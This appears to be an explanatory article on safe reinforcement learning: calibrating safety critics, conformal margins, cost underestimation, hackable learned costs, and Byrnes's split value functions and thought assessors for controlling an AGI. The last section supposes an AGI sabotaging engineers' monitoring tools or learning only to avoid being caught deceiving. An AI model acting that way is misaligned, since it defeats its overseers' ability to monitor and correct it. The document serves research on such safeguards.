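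A fixed window avoids the distortion from discounting, but the critic's output is still not a true probability. As the robot improves, falls become rare and the critic could stop recognizing them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe cases separately and fill 80% of each training batch with them. If only 1% of real states led to a fall, a critic that couldn't tell states apart would learn from these batches to estimate a risk of roughly 70% to 80% for every state.

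The experiments compared two versions of the critic. The state-only version scores only states, so to judge an action it needs a simulator with standard settings to predict the next state. The state-action version scores the state and action together and learns from what happened next in training.

With stronger pushes and uneven ground, robots with the state-action critic succeeded more often than those with the state-only critic. The state-only critic made errors because the standard simulator no longer matched the robot's surroundings. In one run, its safety estimate fell to about 0.5 for the state the simulator predicted but stayed close to 1 for the state the robot actually reached, so the safety system's correction to the robot's movement was apparently unnecessary.

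Random errors in the robot's own actions gave a different result. The state-action critic did slightly better when the errors were rare, but the state-only critic did better when they were frequent. Ju and colleagues explain that the state-action critic takes the action as an input, so large and frequent errors affect it directly. These comparisons measure how often the whole system succeeded, so they are only indirect evidence of either critic's accuracy.

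They tested the state-action critic's accuracy directly, with pushes on both kinds of ground. It had trained only on flat ground.

| | Flat ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 61.6% | 58.0% |
| Average warning before a predicted failure | 30 steps | 25 steps |

The share of missed dangers more than doubled, while false alarms became slightly rarer. An engineer who judged the critic only by its false alarms would have thought it had improved.

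The figures aren't quite consistent, however. If the critic misjudged 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy on flat ground should be at least 92%, not 61.6%. If the two error rates are instead shares of all episodes, accuracy should still be about 85%. The rise in missed dangers is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

### Disagreement between critics as a warning

One way to detect unfamiliar input is to train several critics and check how much their estimates differ. Ju and colleagues train five, each starting from different random weights. The training data push all five towards similar estimates in familiar states but constrain them less in unfamiliar ones, where their estimates tend to spread out.

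In a run that Ju and colleagues plot, the spread peaked as predicted safety dropped sharply. It also rose during the state-only critic's needless correction, when the robot was probably in little danger. So a large spread is a reason to doubt the estimate, but it doesn't show that the state is dangerous.

The system bases its safety estimate on the most pessimistic critics, which makes it more cautious when the critics disagree. But it also allows a larger violation of the safety condition when they disagree, on the grounds that the estimate is less trustworthy. An auditor who sees strong disagreement therefore can't assume that the robot will act more carefully.

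Agreement is also weak evidence that an estimate is right, because critics trained on the same data can share the same mistake. If that data includes no ice, all five might give ice the same estimate as ordinary floor.

### Choosing a margin from past errors

Another precaution is to leave a margin for error. Kwon and colleagues' shield acts when forecast glucose drops below 80 mg/dL, although the clinical limit is 70. They chose this margin because it is about twice the forecast's typical error. Conformal prediction sets the margin more systematically by calculating it from the errors themselves, and it bounds how often the critic will miss a danger.

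Suppose an auditor has records of 99 collisions that the critic did not train on and will accept missing 10% of future collisions. The auditor calculates how far the critic's score fell short of 1 for each collision, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7, that becomes the margin, and the auditor raises an alarm at any score of 0.3 or more.

Suppose a 100th collision is about to happen. If it resembles the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The alarm misses it only if its error is larger than 0.7, which would put it in one of the last ten places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

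In general, with n harmful cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to set the point at which a robot treats a scene as a failure. The argument doesn't depend on how the critic works, so it holds even for a very bad one. A bad critic needs a larger margin and raises more false alarms, which the method does not limit.

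The method needs at least nine harmful cases to bound the miss rate at 10%, and at least 99 to bound it at 1%, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The bound holds on average over the sets of cases the auditor might have collected, so with a 10% bound and one particular set of 99 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 7% or 13%.

The auditor must also calibrate the margin on dangerous states. If 5% of states are dangerous, a margin large enough for 94% of all states could be too small for every dangerous one.

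### When new cases differ from the old ones

The bound depends on the new case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If the robot moves to a building with glass walls, which the critic always scores at 0.1, and half of all collisions there involve glass, the alarm misses all of those and about 10% of the rest. The miss rate is then 55%, although the original calculation still gives a bound of 10%.

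Using the margin can itself break the assumption. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while avoiding another coming the other way. An ordinary controller drives until a reachability critic predicts danger, and then a learned safe controller takes over. They measured the critic's errors on 10,000 states recorded with the safe controller set to take over when the critic's estimate reached zero. They then added the margin, which makes the safe controller take over earlier. As a result, the car reaches different states from those in the calibration data, and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may invalidate the bound.

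They trained five critics, each with its own safe controller, and calibrated each for a 6% error rate. The table lists them from the smallest margin to the largest.

| Critic | Margin | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 of 50 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 of 50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 of 50 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 of 50 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 of 50 |

Of the five critics, the one with the largest margin had the most failures, although the ordinary controller alone had even more (23). Tabbara and colleagues attribute the critic's failures to its large margin, which brings in the safe controller far from danger, in states where it had little training. But a large margin also means that the critic often overestimated what its safe controller could achieve, so the critic and controller may have been a poor pair to begin with. Either way, failures rose with margin across the five critics,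 so an auditor could treat an unusually large margin as a warning about the whole system.

Combining the five critics gave two failures in 50 runs, close to the result for the best single critic. The combined rule is much less cautious than Ju and colleagues' method, because the ordinary controller keeps running as long as at least one critic classifies it as safe.

To restore a guarantee, Tabbara and colleagues run the finished system from new starting points and count the failures. With two failures in 50 runs, their formula gives a 48/51 chance, or about 94%, that the next run will be safe. The test certifies the car's behaviour under those conditions but doesn't show whether any particular critic reading is right. Anyone who changes the margin has to repeat the test.

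A guarantee for one quantity can also fail to hold for another. Agrawal and colleagues' robot receives a picture of a situation to avoid and measures how similar the current scene is to it. They calibrate a threshold on this similarity score but apply it to a safety value that forecasts how close the robot will come to that situation. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, the bound covers only the similarity score, so the robot may recognise a failure reliably and still forecast it badly.

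### Calibration from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, measured the calibration of networks that predict whether a system that steers by camera will be safe a given number of steps later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car called a Donkey Car.

The raw scores were often poorly calibrated. For one simple network, the average gap between predicted and actual safety was 13.9 percentage points for the racing car at 180 steps, and 28.0 for the Donkey Car at 90 steps. Mao and colleagues used held-out data to learn a correction that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. This cut the gaps to 0.9 and 7.5 points.

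They also used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. The bounds held in 96% to 98.5% of cases on average, compared with a target of 95%. The average bound was 9.2 percentage points for the racing car and 6.3 for the Donkey Car. These bounds apply to the average of a group of predictions with similar scores, so a single prediction could be much further off. The calibration and test data came from random splits of the same recordings, so the results show how well the method works when conditions stay the same.

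A separate experiment shows how a change in the images can affect safety judgments. Some of the predictors first generate the expected future camera image, and a second network, the evaluator, judges whether it shows a safe scene. The generated images can be distorted. The table shows how often the evaluator rated an unsafe scene as safe.

| System | Normal images | Distorted images | Distorted images, after adaptation |
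|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.42% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Cart and pole | 0.53% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Donkey Car | 2.69% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

On the racing car, an evaluator that had missed almost no unsafe scenes missed more than half of them after conditions changed. The adaptation method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and adjusts the evaluator to give a confident, consistent answer across all of them. This needs no safety labels, so it can be used in new conditions, and it helped in all three systems. But it can also make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer, and the adapted evaluator still missed about one in six unsafe scenes for the cart and pole.

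For journeys unlike any in the training data, Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal bounds, which they expect to widen as the predictions become less certain. But the method fixes the width in advance for each range of scores, so a confidently wrong prediction about an unfamiliar road gets the same narrow bound as a confident prediction about a familiar one.

### Hazards that the sensors cannot detect

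All of Mao and colleagues' predictors rely on danger being visible in the images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots for which this isn't true. The robots used world models, networks that learn a compressed description of a scene and predict how it will change.

In one task, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The safety system lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal camera and an ordinary one, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials when it had only the ordinary camera.

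Kim and colleagues propose a way to find such gaps before anyone relies on the robot. They train a simple classifier to tell safe moments from unsafe ones using the world model's encoding of each image, then estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety the image removes. For the wax, ordinary images removed 22% and thermal images 80%. The classifier was 87% accurate with ordinary images, mostly because safe moments were common. Its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally.

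The robot doesn't always need to carry the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues trained another world model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones. Using only an ordinary camera, the robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the temperature at which it did so varied much more than with a thermal camera. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but couldn't tell how hot the wax was. Bolla's robot-arm critics, by contrast, recognised dangerous states but could barely tell which action was safer.

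In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the risk below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with a touch sensor did so only once.

Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills to set an alarm threshold by conformal prediction, with a target miss rate of 12%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice 14% of the time, both with and without the touch sensor. Calibration limited the missed spills but couldn't make up for the information the camera lacked, so the camera-only threshold had to be very low, at 0.02 compared with 0.24 with the touch sensor. At that threshold, the robot also refused most harmless movements. It poured from an empty bottle in only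 18% of trials, compared with 60% with the touch sensor.

A safety system can also learn the wrong behavior when a hazard is hidden. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle on a hot surface, with a camera that shows heat damage only after the vehicle has left. With thermal images, the safety system learned to drive off before the vehicle overheated. With ordinary images alone, it learned to stop on the hot surface, where the damage would never become visible.

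## Policies trained against a cost estimate that is too low

Training can make a cost estimate misleading even if the environment never changes. It moves the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates is enough to favour these errors, with no intent on the policy's part.

### How choosing the lowest estimate selects for errors

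Take a state with ten available actions, each with a true cost of 0.5. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic is therefore right on average about each action, but the lowest of its ten estimates averages about 0.35. The bias grows with the number of actions:

| Actions to choose from | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one scores below 0.3 |
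|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 90% |

With a hundred actions, a filter that rejects anything scoring 0.3 or more would usually let one through, even though every action has a true cost of 0.5. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because similar actions tend to share the same error. But an auditor who tested this critic on random actions would find no bias, because the bias appears only in the actions the policy picks.

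Thrun and Schwartz described the problem in 1993 for ordinary Q-learning, where the agent picks the highest value and so overestimates its reward. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply the argument to cost, where the inequality points the other way:

E[min_a (Q_C(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q_C(s, a)

Here ε_a is an error that averages zero for each action. A cost critic's target normally uses the policy's next action rather than the action with the lowest predicted cost. But training the policy to lower its predicted cost moves it towards that action, so the targets are still biased low. This bias then accumulates through the Bellman backup. If selection makes every target 0.01 too low, the final estimate is too low by 0.01/(1 − γ). That is about 0.03 at γ = 0.7 and 1 at γ = 0.99, which is enough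 to hide a collision that is certain to happen.

### Why the error matters more for cost than for reward

A cost critic has to estimate the size of costs accurately as well as rank actions, because training compares its estimate with a budget. A reward critic that underestimates every action by 20% is still useful, since the best action still scores highest. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small error in the cost estimate can move the penalty weight λ in the wrong direction. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 30 and the estimate is 24, λ falls when it should rise, which gives the policy less reason to avoid harm.

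To measure the error in the critic's cost estimates, Wu and colleagues trained agents with SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

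Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for two other algorithms, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ according to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its trend. Both algorithms produced cost estimates that were consistently too low during training.

Selection may not account for the whole gap, because unfinished training can also leave the estimates too low at the discount of 0.99 that Gao and colleagues used. The critic in their own algorithm scores states, not actions, so selection can act only through the states that an action leads to. One could estimate the effect of unfinished training by training a new critic for equally long on a fixed policy that had never learned from that critic.

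### Remembering where harm happened

Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in the memory and calculates an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

c_I = √(Σ 0.001 / (l² + 0.001))

The sum runs over the ten remembered states, and l is the distance to each one after a random projection has compressed the states to fewer dimensions. If all ten are at a distance of 0.01, the intrinsic cost is 3.0. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. MICE then rescales these values and adds them to the critic's target:

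target = c + β c_I + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

MICE raises the cost estimate most where the agent has recently come to harm. The weight β, which scales this increase, rises when the critic's estimate is below the true cost and falls when it is above. The true cost is unknown, so MICE substitutes the cost observed when the current policy runs. It also shrinks β towards zero during training so that the critic can settle on the ordinary expected cost. If the policy kept training after that, the critic could presumably start underestimating the cost again.

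The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Each agent trained for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It also reduced violations on the navigation tasks, while earning rewards similar to or higher than those of the other methods. The paper presents these results as curves, without an overall percentage for the reduction. The gap between estimated and observed cost moved close to zero.

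Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant worked less well. Adding 5 everywhere led to more violations than adding 3, so the intrinsic cost doesn't help merely by raising the estimates. But the memory can't correct an underestimate for a hazard the agent has never encountered, because it contains only past harm.

### Upper bounds from several critics

Wu and colleagues train several critics from different starting weights and replace the single estimate with an upper bound:

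upper bound = mean + k × standard deviation

If five critics estimate an action's cost as 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The upper bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 0.82 with k = 2 and 0.50 with k = 0.5. An action can no longer look safe just because one critic's estimate is far too low, but the agent may avoid some safe actions.

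To reduce this excess caution, Wu and colleagues also make the penalty rise as soon as the bound exceeds the budget, without waiting for λ to increase, and fall as soon as the bound drops below the budget. The policy then changes less from one update to the next and gathers more data about the same kind of behaviour. The critics' estimates become more similar, and the bound moves closer to the true cost.

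A simpler method is to take the highest estimate. In the ten-action example, if four critics made independent errors and the agent used the highest score for each action, the lowest of the ten scores would average 0.50, which happens to be correct. With a hundred actions, it would average 0.44. Real critics learn from the same data, so their errors are not independent. Gao and colleagues found that taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation on two navigation tasks but did not remove it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the highest of four estimates when the agent acts, but trains each critic on the higher of two picked at random. A quarter of the time, both picks are the same critic, so taking the higher one does not raise the target.

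Safety also depends on how an agent handles disagreement between cost estimates. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses an ensemble of critics to remove unsafe branches during planning. If the critics disagree too much, the planner ignores their cost estimate and leaves the action available. When the limit on their standard deviation was 0.1, the planner ignored most of the estimates and the agent went over its budget, but with a limit of 0.5 it stayed within budget. Discarding uncertain estimates thus made the agent less safe, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound raises the estimated cost when uncertainty is higher.

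### Critics of the whole cost distribution

An ordinary critic estimates only the average cost, which can hide rare disasters. If an action has a cost of 100 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. The average over the worst 20% of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 50. To estimate CVaR, a distributional critic learns the cost that the agent will stay below with each probability, such as 50%, 80% or 95%.

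Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, train a policy against a critic that estimates the distribution of costs. This helps when a low average cost hides rare, very high costs, but the critic can underestimate those too. They prove that if the critic's typical error across the distribution is δ, its error in the CVaR (the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes) is at most δ/√ε. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the bound is about 3δ.

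The new method therefore sets the penalty weight λ from the costs of recent episodes, not from the critic. WCSAC, an earlier distributional method, sets λ from the critic's estimate, so an underestimate also weakens the penalty. Across ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the new method's average cost stayed within the limit on every task, while WCSAC's exceeded it on one, at 29.1. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of setting λ from observed cost. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit.

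*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) also sets the penalty from measured cost, for teams of agents that train mostly inside a learned simulator. If the cost model predicts exactly half the real cost everywhere, the penalty can still rise until the real cost is within the limit. But if the model predicts zero cost for every action, raising the penalty has no effect, because the penalty is multiplied by the predicted cost.

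The experiments also show that agents can exceed a cost limit for reasons other than bad cost estimates. On one task with a tight limit, the learned penalty rose too slowly and the agents exceeded the limit. With the same kind of cost estimates but a fixed penalty that weighted cost and reward equally, agents stayed within the limit without losing reward.

### Why fresh data helps, and what happens without it

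A critic that is still learning can correct an underestimate that the policy exploits. If it gives a shortcut a cost of 0.02 and the true cost is 0.5, the policy takes the shortcut only until the resulting accidents push the estimate up. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately speeds up this kind of learning. It uses a lower bound on cost to decide what to explore, so the agent tries actions that might be safer than they seem. Correcting each underestimate this way may involve some accidents, so the method suits a simulator better than a real robot.

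An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction. If the dataset contains no trips along the shortcut, the critic's 0.02 is an extrapolation. The policy moves towards the shortcut, and the Bellman backup then uses the 0.02 to compute the targets for earlier states. More training spreads the error because the dataset has no accidents on the shortcut to correct it.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, respond by keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. They train a model to imitate that behaviour and penalise the policy for departing from it. They also prove a limit on how much extra cost the new policy can incur:

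extra cost ≤ (c_max + γA) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the highest cost of a single step, ε measures how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and A is the largest average cost advantage of the recorded actions in any state. The bound is too loose to be useful at typical settings. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, A = 0 and a small departure of ε = 0.01, it allows an extra cost of 1,414, but the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Staying close to the data is still sensible if the recorded behaviour was safe, but offers no protection if it was dangerous.

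### When the cost function is also learned

So far, the critic has forecast a cost that the environment reports correctly. If people's preferences define the cost, the cost function itself can also be too low. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) test this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, using simulated robots for which the true cost is known. They learn cost functions from comparisons between runs and from labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe, as in Safe RLHF. They then train a policy to keep its average learned cost at or below zero.

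A learned cost can rank and label every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 and one has a true cost of 150, with a limit of 20. The average is 24, over the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each of the nine safe runs and +1 for the unsafe one gets every comparison and label right, but its average is −0.8, which looks safe.

Li and colleagues address this with a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe runs above a positive number rather than just above zero. The table shows the true cost after training and the limit for each task.

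| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard preference model | With a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The policies trained on the standard preference model exceeded the limit on true cost in five of the six tasks, by 35% in Goal, although Li and colleagues' training curves indicate that these policies had stayed within the limit on learned cost. The policies trained with a dead zone kept their average true cost within the limit in every task. Learned costs can also be too high. An agent trained with another method, RLSF, had a true cost of only 4.26 in Button, but it was so cautious that its reward was negative.

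New labels during training helped here too. In Goal, the true cost was 22.70 with a cost function trained only on data collected in advance, and 18.50 when that function was updated with labels for the policy's own runs. These updates adjust the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the observed share. This useful check would still miss the error in the ten-run example, where both shares are 10%.

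Li and colleagues also tried their method on a small language model, for which no true cost exists. The learned cost averaged −3.03 for their method and −2.97 for Safe RLHF. But a language model acting as judge gave their method a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. So even without a true cost, a second measure can reveal differences that barely show in the learned cost.

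### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal definition of this kind of failure in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and extends. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies:

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

R and R′ then rank the two policies in opposite order. Lower cost is better, so a learned cost is hackable if it can rate the more harmful of two policies as safer. If a cautious driver has a true cost of 10 and a reckless driver has a true cost of 30, but their learned costs are 12 and 8, training on the learned cost favours the reckless driver. The same test works for a critic if we rank whole policies by their predicted cost.

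Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of proxy are unhackable when the available policies include every small variation on some policy, as they do when a network can adjust its action probabilities freely. One kind ranks all these policies exactly as the true function does, and the other gives them all the same score. If the list of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies exist under mild conditions.

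A learned cost can be unhackable and still let policies exceed a cost limit. If the learned cost is exactly half the true cost, it ranks every policy correctly, so it is unhackable in this sense. But with a limit of 25, policies with true costs of 30 and 40 have learned costs of 15 and 20, so both pass.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for agents that plan with a learned model of what happens next. Even if the cost function is exactly right, an error in the predicted future can make the more harmful of two policies look safer, including when both are close to optimal. The usual conditions on a finite list of policies don't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists, as they do for reward functions.

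The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before such reversals become large. Let δ be the model's largest error in next-state probabilities, from 0 to 1, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. To rule out cases where the model favours one policy by more than one unit of cost and reality favours the other by more than one unit, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) can be at most:

H = 1 + 1/√δ

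An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps (a discount of 0.99) requires an error of about 0.01% or less. These are worst-case limits for problems with finitely many states and actions. They show that a harmful reversal can exist, but not that training will find it.

### What to conclude from uniformly low predicted cost

If a trained policy has a low predicted cost everywhere, it may have learned to be safe, it may have moved to places where the critic underestimates the cost, or the critic may give everything a low score. We can't tell which from the predictions alone. They are also weaker evidence of safety than equally low predictions from a critic that played no part in training, because training pushed them down.

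Staging some known hazards would show whether the critic can still give a high score. To check whether its low scores are right, an auditor has to run the finished policy on new episodes, let it choose its own actions, and compare the critic's predictions with the observed cost, using the same discount as the critic. The auditor also has to measure harm directly, because a learned cost function could repeat the critic's error.

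If the critic's cost estimates are too low for the actions the policy chooses but about right for other actions in the same states, the likely cause is that the policy selects actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Testing the other actions requires taking them, so this is best done in a simulator.

The comparison doesn't need many runs to reveal a large error. The delivery robot on wet tiles has a predicted collision risk of 2% and a true risk of 10%, so about ten out of 100 trips would end in a collision, and the chance of four or fewer is only 2%. Very low predictions are much harder to confirm. Even 100 trips without a collision are compatible with a true risk of almost 3%.

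The auditor should also make the comparison separately for each kind of situation. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), some policies met their cost budget on average but broke the limit in one scenario. For another policy, the researchers ran 400 calibration missions in one scenario and found violations in 21, or 5.3%. They then lowered the risk threshold from 0.050 to 0.013. With the lower threshold, the policy violated the limit in one of 200 test missions when it sampled its actions, and in five when it always took its most probable one. In some other scenarios, the policy never committed to a course of action during calibration, so the researchers had no outcomes to check.

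## Byrnes's proposal to split an advanced agent's value function

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed giving separate forecasts to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent far more capable than any built so far that could learn and plan across most of the tasks people can do. He expects an AGI to work somewhat like a human brain, with a learned model of the world that produces possible thoughts and plans, and a value function that scores them. Byrnes called the proposal brainstorming and reported no experiments.

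### A value for each reward

Byrnes expects designers to build an AGI's reward from parts that mean different things to them, such as one reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. Normally the parts are added up before the agent learns from them. In his version the agent receives each part separately and learns a value for each:

V_c(s) ← V_c(s) + α [r_c + γ V_c(s′) − V_c(s)]

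V_c forecasts future reward of type c, r_c is the reward of that type just received, and α is the learning rate. The agent adds up the values to compare plans. It trains its policy on the sum of the errors in the brackets, as an ordinary agent would use its single error. In principle, splitting the value function doesn't change the agent's behavior. Game-playing agents with a value head for each reward already choose actions by the same sum of values.

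Byrnes's first motive is interpretability. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AGI is thinking about its own thought processes. It may be planning to sabotage the engineer's monitoring tools, or improving its reasoning in a way the engineer would welcome. A single value would be high in both cases. Separate values would show which reward the agent expects, but they may not distinguish these cases. If sabotage would help the agent carry out yesterday's command, it would raise the same value as honest work on the command.

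The second motive is control. When engineers change the reward of a trained agent, its values take time to catch up, because this kind of learning passes a change back roughly one step per episode. Byrnes compares this to a person who suddenly stops caring about admiration. He would soon stop telling jokes, but if he had become a football fan only to fit in with his friends, he might go on watching football for months. Byrnes thinks that retraining an early AGI from scratch could take a year or more, and wants a correction to work as quickly as a car's steering wheel. With separate values, engineers could change the weights w_c in the total at any time:

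total value = Σ w_c V_c(s)

Setting a weight to zero would remove that reward from every comparison at once. The policy would still propose the plans it had learned, but they would no longer score well. Byrnes thinks this would probably make separate values a useful part of a system for controlling an AGI, though not a solution to the whole problem. He expects the dangerous plans to be new and inventive, so the agent would almost certainly have to evaluate them before acting.

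### How much changes at once

Reweighting can lead to poor choices, because each value is an estimate of the reward the agent will get if it keeps behaving as it did before. Suppose a robot can enter a room that contains a delivery worth 10 points and a fast charger worth 6, but has time for only one of them. A slow charger outside is worth 4. The robot would choose the delivery, so its values for entering the room are 10 for deliveries and 0 for charging. If engineers set the weight on deliveries to zero, the room's total falls to 0 and the robot uses the slow charger, although the fast one is now the best option. The robot immediately stops pursuing deliveries, but needs more training to pursue the remaining reward well.

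One commenter on the proposal objected that an agent that plans ahead doesn't need separate values to adapt quickly, because it can foresee that the old reward is gone and change its plans. Psychologists look for this kind of quick change to test whether a mouse is planning its route through a maze or following learned values. Byrnes didn't fully agree, saying that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many different designs. The objection is strongest for an agent that works out every consequence afresh. Many planners look only a few steps ahead and rely on a learned value for everything later, and that value would still be out of date.

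Other commenters pointed out that parts of the idea already existed. Successor features, for example, are learned forecasts that an agent can reweight for a new task. OpenAI Five, an agent that played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnosis.

Byrnes estimates that separate values would add a few percent to the compute needed to run the system. In a network with 100 million weights and 1,000 units in its last hidden layer, going from one value output to twenty adds only 19,000 weights. He suspects that the forecasts might become more accurate, since the network would no longer have to learn that the total mixes unrelated things. A separate policy for each reward would take several times as much compute, so he leaves policy learning unchanged. Nobody has measured how much compute either change would add for an AGI.

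### Thought assessors

In a series of essays that began in 2022, Byrnes developed the idea into what he calls thought assessors. Each assessor is a learned function that takes the agent's current thought or plan and forecasts an outcome that the designers chose. Byrnes based the assessors on the brain's involuntary reactions, such as salivating at the thought of food. They learn from what later turns out to be true, so they can forecast things that carry no reward.

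Some assessors would cover safety, such as whether a plan involves deceiving anyone or tampering with the agent's own motivations. Others would cover the task, such as designing a better solar panel. Byrnes also suggests 30,000 assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, purely for people to read. An engineer could then see, for example, that a plan has something to do with dogs.

A safety assessor could distinguish sabotage from honest work even if both served the same command. The agent would also use the assessor's output when choosing, so changing that output could change the agent's behaviour. The dictionary assessors would not affect behaviour in this way, and they could show what a plan is about but not whether the agent regards it as dangerous.

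Training the safety assessors is harder than defining them. People could label videos in which one person deceives another, but an agent that learned from these might come to dislike deception by anyone and try to stop people from deceiving each other, whereas designers want it to avoid deceiving people itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it. Labeling the agent's own actions instead would mean letting it take actions that might be dangerous. And since people can label only the deceptions they notice, the assessor might learn to predict whether the agent will be caught.

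Assessors could fail on unfamiliar plans too. Byrnes suggests rejecting a plan when there are signs of this, such as high uncertainty or new kinds of disagreement among the assessors. But an agent that rejected too many plans would be useless, and he expects developers would then make it less cautious until it got things done, perhaps to an unsafe level. A search through many plans would also favour those whose harm the assessors underestimate, as happens when a policy trains against a cost critic.

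### The case for vector-valued rewards

Byrnes thinks adding up the assessors' outputs is probably a mistake, because one extremely good score could offset a disastrous one. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly for keeping rewards separate. They were responding to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence, and that a weighted sum can represent several objectives.

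Part of their answer is that some good compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Take three plans:

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 10w and plan B scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while plan C always scores 4. A designer who wants a balanced plan needs a different rule, such as picking the plan whose lower score is highest.

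With such rules, it matters whether the agent transforms each reward or the forecast, a complication raised in the discussion under Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of a cost of 10, and the designer squares costs to make large ones count more. The forecast cost is 1, and its square is still 1. Squaring each possible cost before averaging gives 10, which would make the agent much more careful.

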